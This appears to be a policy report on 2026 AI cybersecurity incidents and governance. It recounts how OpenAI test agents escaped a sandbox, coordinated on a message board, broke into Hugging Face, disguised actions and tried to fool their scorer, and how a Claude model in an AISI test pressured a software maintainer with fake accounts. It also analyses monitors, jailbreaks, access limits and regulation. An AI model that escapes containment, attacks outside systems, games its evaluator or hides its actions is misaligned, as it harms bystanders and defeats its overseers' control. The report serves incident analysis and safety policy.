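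| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked the server out | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again, started a new board and found exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI reports no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
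| 16–17 July | Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI therefore missed at least three warnings, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The June warning is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, and the test still continued. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. If so, the responders' findings had not reached those leaders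 eight days later. The leaders treated the outage as an ordinary security fault and closed the routes the agents had used, but did nothing about the agents' habit of looking for new ones. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

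In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the attack on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after Hugging Face had told the public. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so it might well have identified the source without OpenAI's help, but a smaller victim with no security team might have found nothing.

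### What the agents did

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. At that scale, a tendency that appears in a few per cent of runs is enough to produce a large attack.

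About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on ExploitGym, the test of exploit-writing that OpenAI later used on GPT-6 Astra. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on one of them had no legitimate way to succeed, and OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent.

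OpenAI reviewed the prototype's training and found part of the cause there. In some training tasks, agents had tampered with the systems around them to get an answer and been rewarded for it. This probing became more frequent over one of the training runs. The company had therefore been reinforcing the behaviour before anyone gave the model a hacking test.

The agents divided up the work and followed informal leaders. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on the company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others called the attack unethical and left. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

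The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from control of one small process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private datasets, and collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used other people's accounts on several more services. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

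None of this raised the agents' scores. Many already had the correct answers through a simpler form of cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions out of reach would deal with theft, but an agent trying to deceive its evaluator would still have a reason to attack whatever it thinks the evaluator relies on.

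### Why the safeguards were off

To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI followed standard practice and ran the tests with fewer refusals and without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products.

That reason does not explain every missing safeguard. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests, even though a monitor that only watches would not have changed the scores. The tests also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that limit what OpenAI's products do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. A model that steals its answers spoils the measurement, though developers could argue that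 such instructions might also spoil it by making the model less inventive on its assigned task.

Better isolation would also not have made the test less accurate. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated", but agents on supposedly separate tasks shared a server that could reach the internet. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the server's software. OpenAI could not have patched those flaws in advance, but it could have assumed that models built to find unknown flaws might find one there, and added a second barrier behind the server.

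### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from the sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in stricter virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so one flaw should no longer be enough to allow an escape. The company is also changing how it trains models so that they report a broken task or stop when they cannot finish it honestly, and distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them.

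OpenAI says that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but optimistic, because the company made it after studying the incident closely, and the next incident may look different.

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June the alert reached the right people, who understood much of what was happening and let the test run. The more important change may therefore be the set of rules about who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in June the test continued by default.

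Stopping a model takes time even when everyone agrees to stop it. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family by 23 July. Six days later it found another version still running. It is now building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once.

The company also paused some training, at real cost. The summer's incidents went well beyond Hugging Face. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) mentions attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also describes earlier Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of those examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies,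 and the total includes both trivial and serious cases. Even so, it suggests that what happened to Hugging Face was an extreme example of a common problem.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Outsiders asked for details almost at once. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. The report is long and often unflattering to the company, and most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from it.

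METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day. OpenAI had agreed to an investigation limited to seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. It set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May, the warning later that month and the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's network up to 19 July. The terms also excluded the quality of the safeguards and of OpenAI's response. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them.

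The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, of two days. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and increased the number of agents' records it gave them from about 285 to about 1,300. The extra time and data changed the report substantially. For instance, the investigators learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of one of the leading agents. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a less detailed report with more mistakes.

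The investigators could not run the research prototype. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model, a sensible precaution after it had attacked another company. But without access to the model, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the situation with small changes to see what set off the attack or whether the model would have done something worse.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version of the report. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest and said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, which they spent on the investigation.

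The investigators needed the credits because the records were far too long for three people to read. AI agents did most of the reading, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators say they might not have noticed if Sol had lied to them. They checked samples by hand where they could, so the broad findings are probably sound, but details that rest on the agents' summaries are less reliable.

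The records may contain false entries. At least 96 records, about 7%, included actions that agents had disguised, all apparently in small experiments. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, one statement is wrong, and an outsider cannot tell which.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thank OpenAI for its openness. That description is fair if the alternative is no outside investigation, which a company can choose under a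 voluntary system.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the investigators' work also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, took a harsher view. The reader praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI could now take credit for an independent investigation even though it had imposed "extremely restrictive terms". The reader contrasted this with the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and does not need an airline's permission. If companies will not offer such access, the reader thought, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

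METR wants more than it got. On 28 July, before its staff went to OpenAI, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

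By that standard, the work at OpenAI was not a root-cause investigation. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose. That explanation may well be correct, since it exposes a fault in the company's own training, but no one outside the company has independently confirmed it.

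### The same accident at a government institute

In July AISI also lost control of a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it was running with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

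AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model's stated values to protect bystanders. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the test.

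A clear prohibition may work better than information about the victim. In AISI's later simulations, which used a different model and set-up, an explicit ban on internet use prevented nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Even with a ban, a tester who has not cut the connection is still relying on the model to obey it.

AISI sells no model and had no launch date to meet, so commercial pressure cannot explain its accident. It needed the safeguards off for the same reason as OpenAI, and it also left the model a way out of the test environment. Moving tests from companies to a public body would change the motives of the people in charge, but it would not by itself protect a software maintainer from a model that can reach outside systems.

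### The cost to people outside the decision

The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, meaning harm that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. OpenAI chose to run the tests, and it decided how much to spend on isolating them and whether to continue after each alarm. Hugging Face had no say, but it had to find the intruders, work out what they had taken and replace its stolen keys. The Modal customer and the people whose accounts the agents used were even further removed from OpenAI's decisions.

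A careful, well-meaning developer that judges every probability correctly may still spend too little on isolation if it counts only its own losses. In an invented example, better isolation costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a break-out from 5% to 1%. A break-out would cost the developer $10 million in repairs and delay, and would cost outsiders $50 million. Better isolation then saves the developer an expected $400,000 (4% of $10 million), which is less than the $1 million it costs. Counting everyone's losses, it saves an expected $2.4 million (4% of $60 million) and is worth buying.

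OpenAI bore a large part of the harm in this incident. It rebuilt systems, moved staff to security work and delayed its research, and those losses may well exceed Hugging Face's. A company that expects such losses already has a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when a break-out does little damage to the developer and nobody traces it back to them, which could easily happen if the victim is less capable.

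Outsiders also benefit from these tests. If OpenAI had never measured what its models could do, hospitals and software makers would have had less warning of what was coming. A rule that made testing too expensive could therefore leave the public worse off. This is a reason to require good containment and compensation for victims rather than simply discourage tests with dangerous models.

According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. He also asked OpenAI to release details for others in the industry to study. OpenAI later published the details and gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cyber models. The $100 million was an opening request meant to benefit defenders in general, so it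 doesn't measure Hugging Face's losses. A victim is in a weak position when its remedy depends on a meeting with the company that harmed it, even if the two are on good terms, as they were here.

### What the law has done so far

Criminal law is poorly suited to this case. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, points out that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a site, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that they were breaking in without permission, but a court cannot convict a model, and it is far from settled whether a model's reasoning could count as its developer's knowledge. The missed warnings may matter more, because restarting the tests after finding that agents had taken over a server is harder to excuse than being surprised by an agent that escapes.

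Some civil claims do not require intent. A negligence claim, for example, depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and OpenAI's own timeline would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. The timeline could also matter in the class action over the break-in and in the California attorney general's investigation, even though state officials did not think SB 53 required a report.

Florida has made the most drastic request. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT harmed the public, including children, and that the company concealed the risks. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction,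 an order that would apply while the case continues, and cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that OpenAI cannot control its technology. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

If the court agreed, the order would cover development inside the company, which rules about release do not. But the case is not well suited to this, because its legal basis is harm to consumers in Florida, while the agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not suing and would receive no money even from a complete victory. OpenAI could also reply that it has since changed the practices that led to the attack, which would make it harder to show that only an immediate order can prevent another one. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that safe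 development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that the company wanted policies that applied to the whole industry.

As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on Florida's motion. METR's president, Chris Painter, has also given the Senate written testimony on the incident and on similar patterns across the industry. Of the pending proposals, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would address the externality most directly, because victims would have a claim whether or not the developer had released the model.

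## Does one developer's restraint matter when others catch up?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model protects the public only until someone else offers the same capability with fewer precautions. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for measuring how long that takes. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make this model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

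### What the partners found and fixed

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

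By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The update gives no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

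Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and posts the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without outside review and may include false alarms, and because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

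There are too few people to check and repair the flaws. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. By November, only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers, although others had already reported some of the rest.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks the programme has achieved little. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list. It also counts only 217 fixes, the number marked in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard shows 629. An earlier post by the same analyst, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers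 had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. This gap is a good reason to discount totals for serious flaws that rely on the model's own ratings.

VulnCheck's other main finding, that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, is harder to interpret. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the historical share of flaws that attackers exploit at 5–6%, which would be 22 to 27 of the 442. The flaws may have been unimportant, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, as the programme was meant to ensure. Many are also only a few months old, so attackers have had less time than usual to exploit them.

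Part of the criticism also overreaches, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, because the public ledger omits the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Outsiders therefore have only the companies' word for most of the programme. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, and also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, Anthropic was withholding something attackers could already get elsewhere. That point is weaker for complete attacks, since no model before Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated break-in to a company network.

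### How access widened

Anthropic loosened the restriction in steps. On 2 June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

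Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. Testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Readers of the two announcements could not tell what standard the safeguards had failed on 2 June and met on 9 June, though the safeguards may well have been adequate and Anthropic had been working on them for months.

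Later that month, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic was right about the other models, the directive had the same problem as one company's voluntary restraint, because it took little away from attackers while cutting defenders off from a tool they were using.

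Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives thieves more places to steal access from. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, when only about 50 organisations were supposed to have it.

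### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI, another American developer, had caught up within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. Riegler and colleagues report that in results AISI published on 30 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The gap is too small to rank the two models. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement in so short a time, so the two companies must have been approaching the same level of ability at the same time.

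OpenAI could still control how people used GPT-5.5, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The most important date for attackers is therefore when an open-weight model reached the level of Mythos Preview.

In July AISI compared GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI put the lag across its tests at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, estimates a lag at the upper end of that range for the later GLM-5.3.

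The most direct evidence came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with better security than the earlier ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Kimi has probably reached Mythos Preview's level too, but this is an inference from two separate comparisons.

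| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | AISI publishes comparable scores for GPT-5.5 | 23 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public, with cyber safeguards | 9 weeks |
| October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 6 months |
| November | Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights | About 7 months |

On this evidence, restraint delayed the first comparable downloadable model by roughly seven months. But this depended on OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-5.5 at the end of April, the delay would have been 23 days, whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. A downloadable one arrived in about five, although one Chinese model and one American rival are too few to count as "many".

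Withholding a model may also slow the followers down. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have matched American models within months partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They need to query the stronger model to do this. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a classifier against distillation. How much either measure delayed Kimi is unknown.

Defenders also keep some advantage after an open-weight model catches up with an old closed one, because closed models have improved since. By the time Kimi matched a model from June, two newer OpenAI models had completed a harder range that AISI had built in the meantime. If cyber time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as open-weight models can. This helps a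 company whose security team has access to those closed models, but not a hospital running software with an unpatched flaw that Kimi can find.

By that measure, the seven months were too short. On 2 November, around the time the weights of a comparable model became public, maintainers had yet to patch about 4,450 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, as far as the company knew. Some of these are false alarms and many are minor, but anyone can now search the same code with a model whose use no one monitors.

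### The tools built around a model

Access limits also assume that the danger lies mainly in the model. Riegler and colleagues argue that it lies in the whole system, which includes the model, the software that directs it and the tools that software can call. They built a small example using a model with 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, that ran on an ordinary laptop. The target was a program of about 550 lines with nine planted security flaws.

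In the full version, several copies of the model took different roles, while conventional software searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program inputs designed to break it, and watched for memory errors. Together they found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the handmade parts, including the pattern search and the prepared inputs. Working alone, the model could not crash the program through any of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two and correctly named the type of flaw for only one.

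The experiment shows that a whole system's score can be a poor measure of the model inside it. It is much weaker evidence that clever tools can replace a frontier model. The researchers had refined their system against these same nine flaws through five versions, and they concede that the perfect score would not carry over to other software. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model. Tools of this kind had missed the FFmpeg flaw five million times.

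AgentFlow, a separate project that Riegler and colleagues cite, provides better support. The same model's success rate on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the software around it. The project's developers also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a real web browser, two of which let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. This took 192 specialised processors running for a week, which a state or a rich criminal group could afford but a lone amateur could not.

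Such tools need experts. The nine-out-of-nine system took months of design and a good knowledge of software security, and the small model could do almost nothing without that system. One could therefore argue that the experiment supports restricting strong models, because a typical attacker lacks this expertise. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but reply that access policies are aimed at state-backed groups and organised crime, which can hire experts. Published tools also spread to people who could not have written them. The attackers that British officials described in November were already combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models.

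The researchers call access limits necessary but insufficient. They want developers to report a capability score as a lower bound on what a model can do, along with the tools and effort that produced it, so that others know what the developer left untested. These reports would also help others estimate a developer's head start, since better software built around an open-weight model may bring it to a dangerous level before its test scores show it.

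### Why each developer may release anyway

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model that is good at hacking. Each can release it now or hold it for six months while defenders patch their systems. The figures that follow are invented. If both hold, each earns $1,000 million over the period. A developer that releases alone takes $500 million of business from the other. But every release leads to attacks, lawsuits and a public backlash that cost each company $300 million, whichever of them was responsible.

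| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A earns $1,000m, B earns $1,000m | A earns $200m, B earns $1,200m |
| **A releases** | A earns $1,200m, B earns $200m | A earns $400m, B earns $400m |

A earns more by releasing whether B holds ($1,200 million against $1,000 million) or releases ($400 million against $200 million). B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $400 million each, although each would have earned $1,000 million if both had held. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the industry in July.

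The result depends on *g*, the business a lone releaser takes from its rival, and *h*, the harm each release does to each company. Whenever *g* is larger than *h*, each company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both companies are still better off if neither releases than if both do, as long as *h* is above zero.

A binding rule changes a company's choice if the penalty for releasing early is larger than *g* minus *h*, which is $200 million here. With a fine of $300 million, a lone releaser ends up with $900 million and would rather wait. Both companies then wait, and neither pays the fine. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, would leave the lone releaser with $1,199 million and would not change its choice.

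A verified agreement can work without a fine. Suppose each company promises to hold back its model, but to release it as soon as it catches the other cheating. If B responds after three months, A earns at the higher rate for half of the six-month period and at the lower rate for the other half, for a total of $800 million. Cheating pays only if A can stay ahead for more than four and a half months. Everyone notices a public release at once, so an agreement about releases would be fairly easy to check. An agreement about training or internal use would be much harder to check and would need inspectors, because a company can break it without anyone outside knowing.

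The example no longer holds if caution attracts customers. If a developer that released alone gained only $200 million of business, it would end up with $900 million and would do better to wait. Anthropic has long hoped for something like this, which its chief executive calls a "race to the top". Glasswing gives the idea some support. Even Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move", and Anthropic set a price for partners to pay once their free credits ran out, so a developer can still earn money from a model it withholds from the public. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without an agreement, which suggests that a developer can bear losing some business during a short delay.

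It fails more worryingly if the harm falls on outsiders. In the example, each company pays $300 million for every release. If hospitals pay instead, *h* is zero, and two companies that both release do as well as two that both wait. If the new models also bring in some extra revenue, both companies will prefer to release. The developers then face no dilemma between them, only an externality like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, and an agreement among developers would not resolve it.

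If a third developer publishes its weights anyway, the two cautious companies lose business to it, and their restraint helps only until that developer catches up. Whether the delay is worth the lost business depends on how many vulnerabilities defenders can fix in the meantime.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, over a thousand employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main concern was AI that automates AI research, and cyberattacks were a lesser one.

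The signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a pause, according to Fortune (2026). An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and the developer and blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, as well as senior staff at Google. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials.

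The signatories know the pressure at first hand, and some would presumably lose money in a slowdown, so their account of it is credible. It is also convenient for them, because if the pressure prevents any company from stopping, no executive is to blame for carrying on, and several signatories have a say in what their companies release. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

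OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which others were calling a generational leap, on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay from around that time in which OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A release alongside such a warning fits the two-developer example, though it would also fit a company that simply thought Astra was safe enough.

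Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is to give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic has promised and which he wants governments to require of other companies. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they will cooperate and others can verify it.

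The order makes sense in the example, because evaluators inside the companies would supply the verification an agreement needs. A company can also take the first step alone without falling behind. The second step is harder, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Under competition law, regulators are generally suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products, and they would struggle to tell an agreement made for safety from one made for profit.

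Amodei also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. It is clearer how to use that time for cybersecurity than for most dangers, since defenders can fix flaws, but judging by the Glasswing figures, they would need many more people.

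The White House accord that followed at the end of September set no limit on the pace of development.

### The same limit for national law

The fine in the two-developer example works because one authority can impose it on both companies. If B is Moonshot, an American fine changes only A's choice. American officials can test a Chinese model, as CAISI did with an earlier Kimi model in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), but they cannot withdraw it. Just Security concludes that safeguards can work as a strategy only if they cover every model with dangerous capabilities, including Chinese open-weight models, and that this will take negotiation as well as regulation.

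National restraint also affects which countries' defenders get a head start. In the spring, European governments had little or no access to Mythos Preview, and the Trump administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. Flaws in widely used software endanger every country that uses it, so a country that keeps the strongest defensive tools at home leaves its allies exposed when open-weight models with similar capabilities arrive.

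A national rule can still give defenders time, as Anthropic did, and it can apply to every developer in its jurisdiction. But with other developers four to seven months behind, a 30-day government check that kept the model from defenders would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the head start, and a six-month review could use up all of it.

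## Could governments do the job better?

The developers' failings justify putting a public authority in charge only if the authority would do better. It would need the skill to test the strongest models and would have to decide quickly enough to leave defenders most of their head start. It would also need protection from political pressure and some power over developers that make no voluntary commitments. Governments have a short record on all of this, most of it from 2026.

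### Whether public testers have the skill

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both test frontier models for their governments. (CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the autumn.) AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's total staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

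AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, and a loan brought its funding for 2026 to about $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer includes it and says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI.

AISI also seems to find more weaknesses than CAISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to Transformer, the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may report more of its findings privately, and Transformer says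 many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington.

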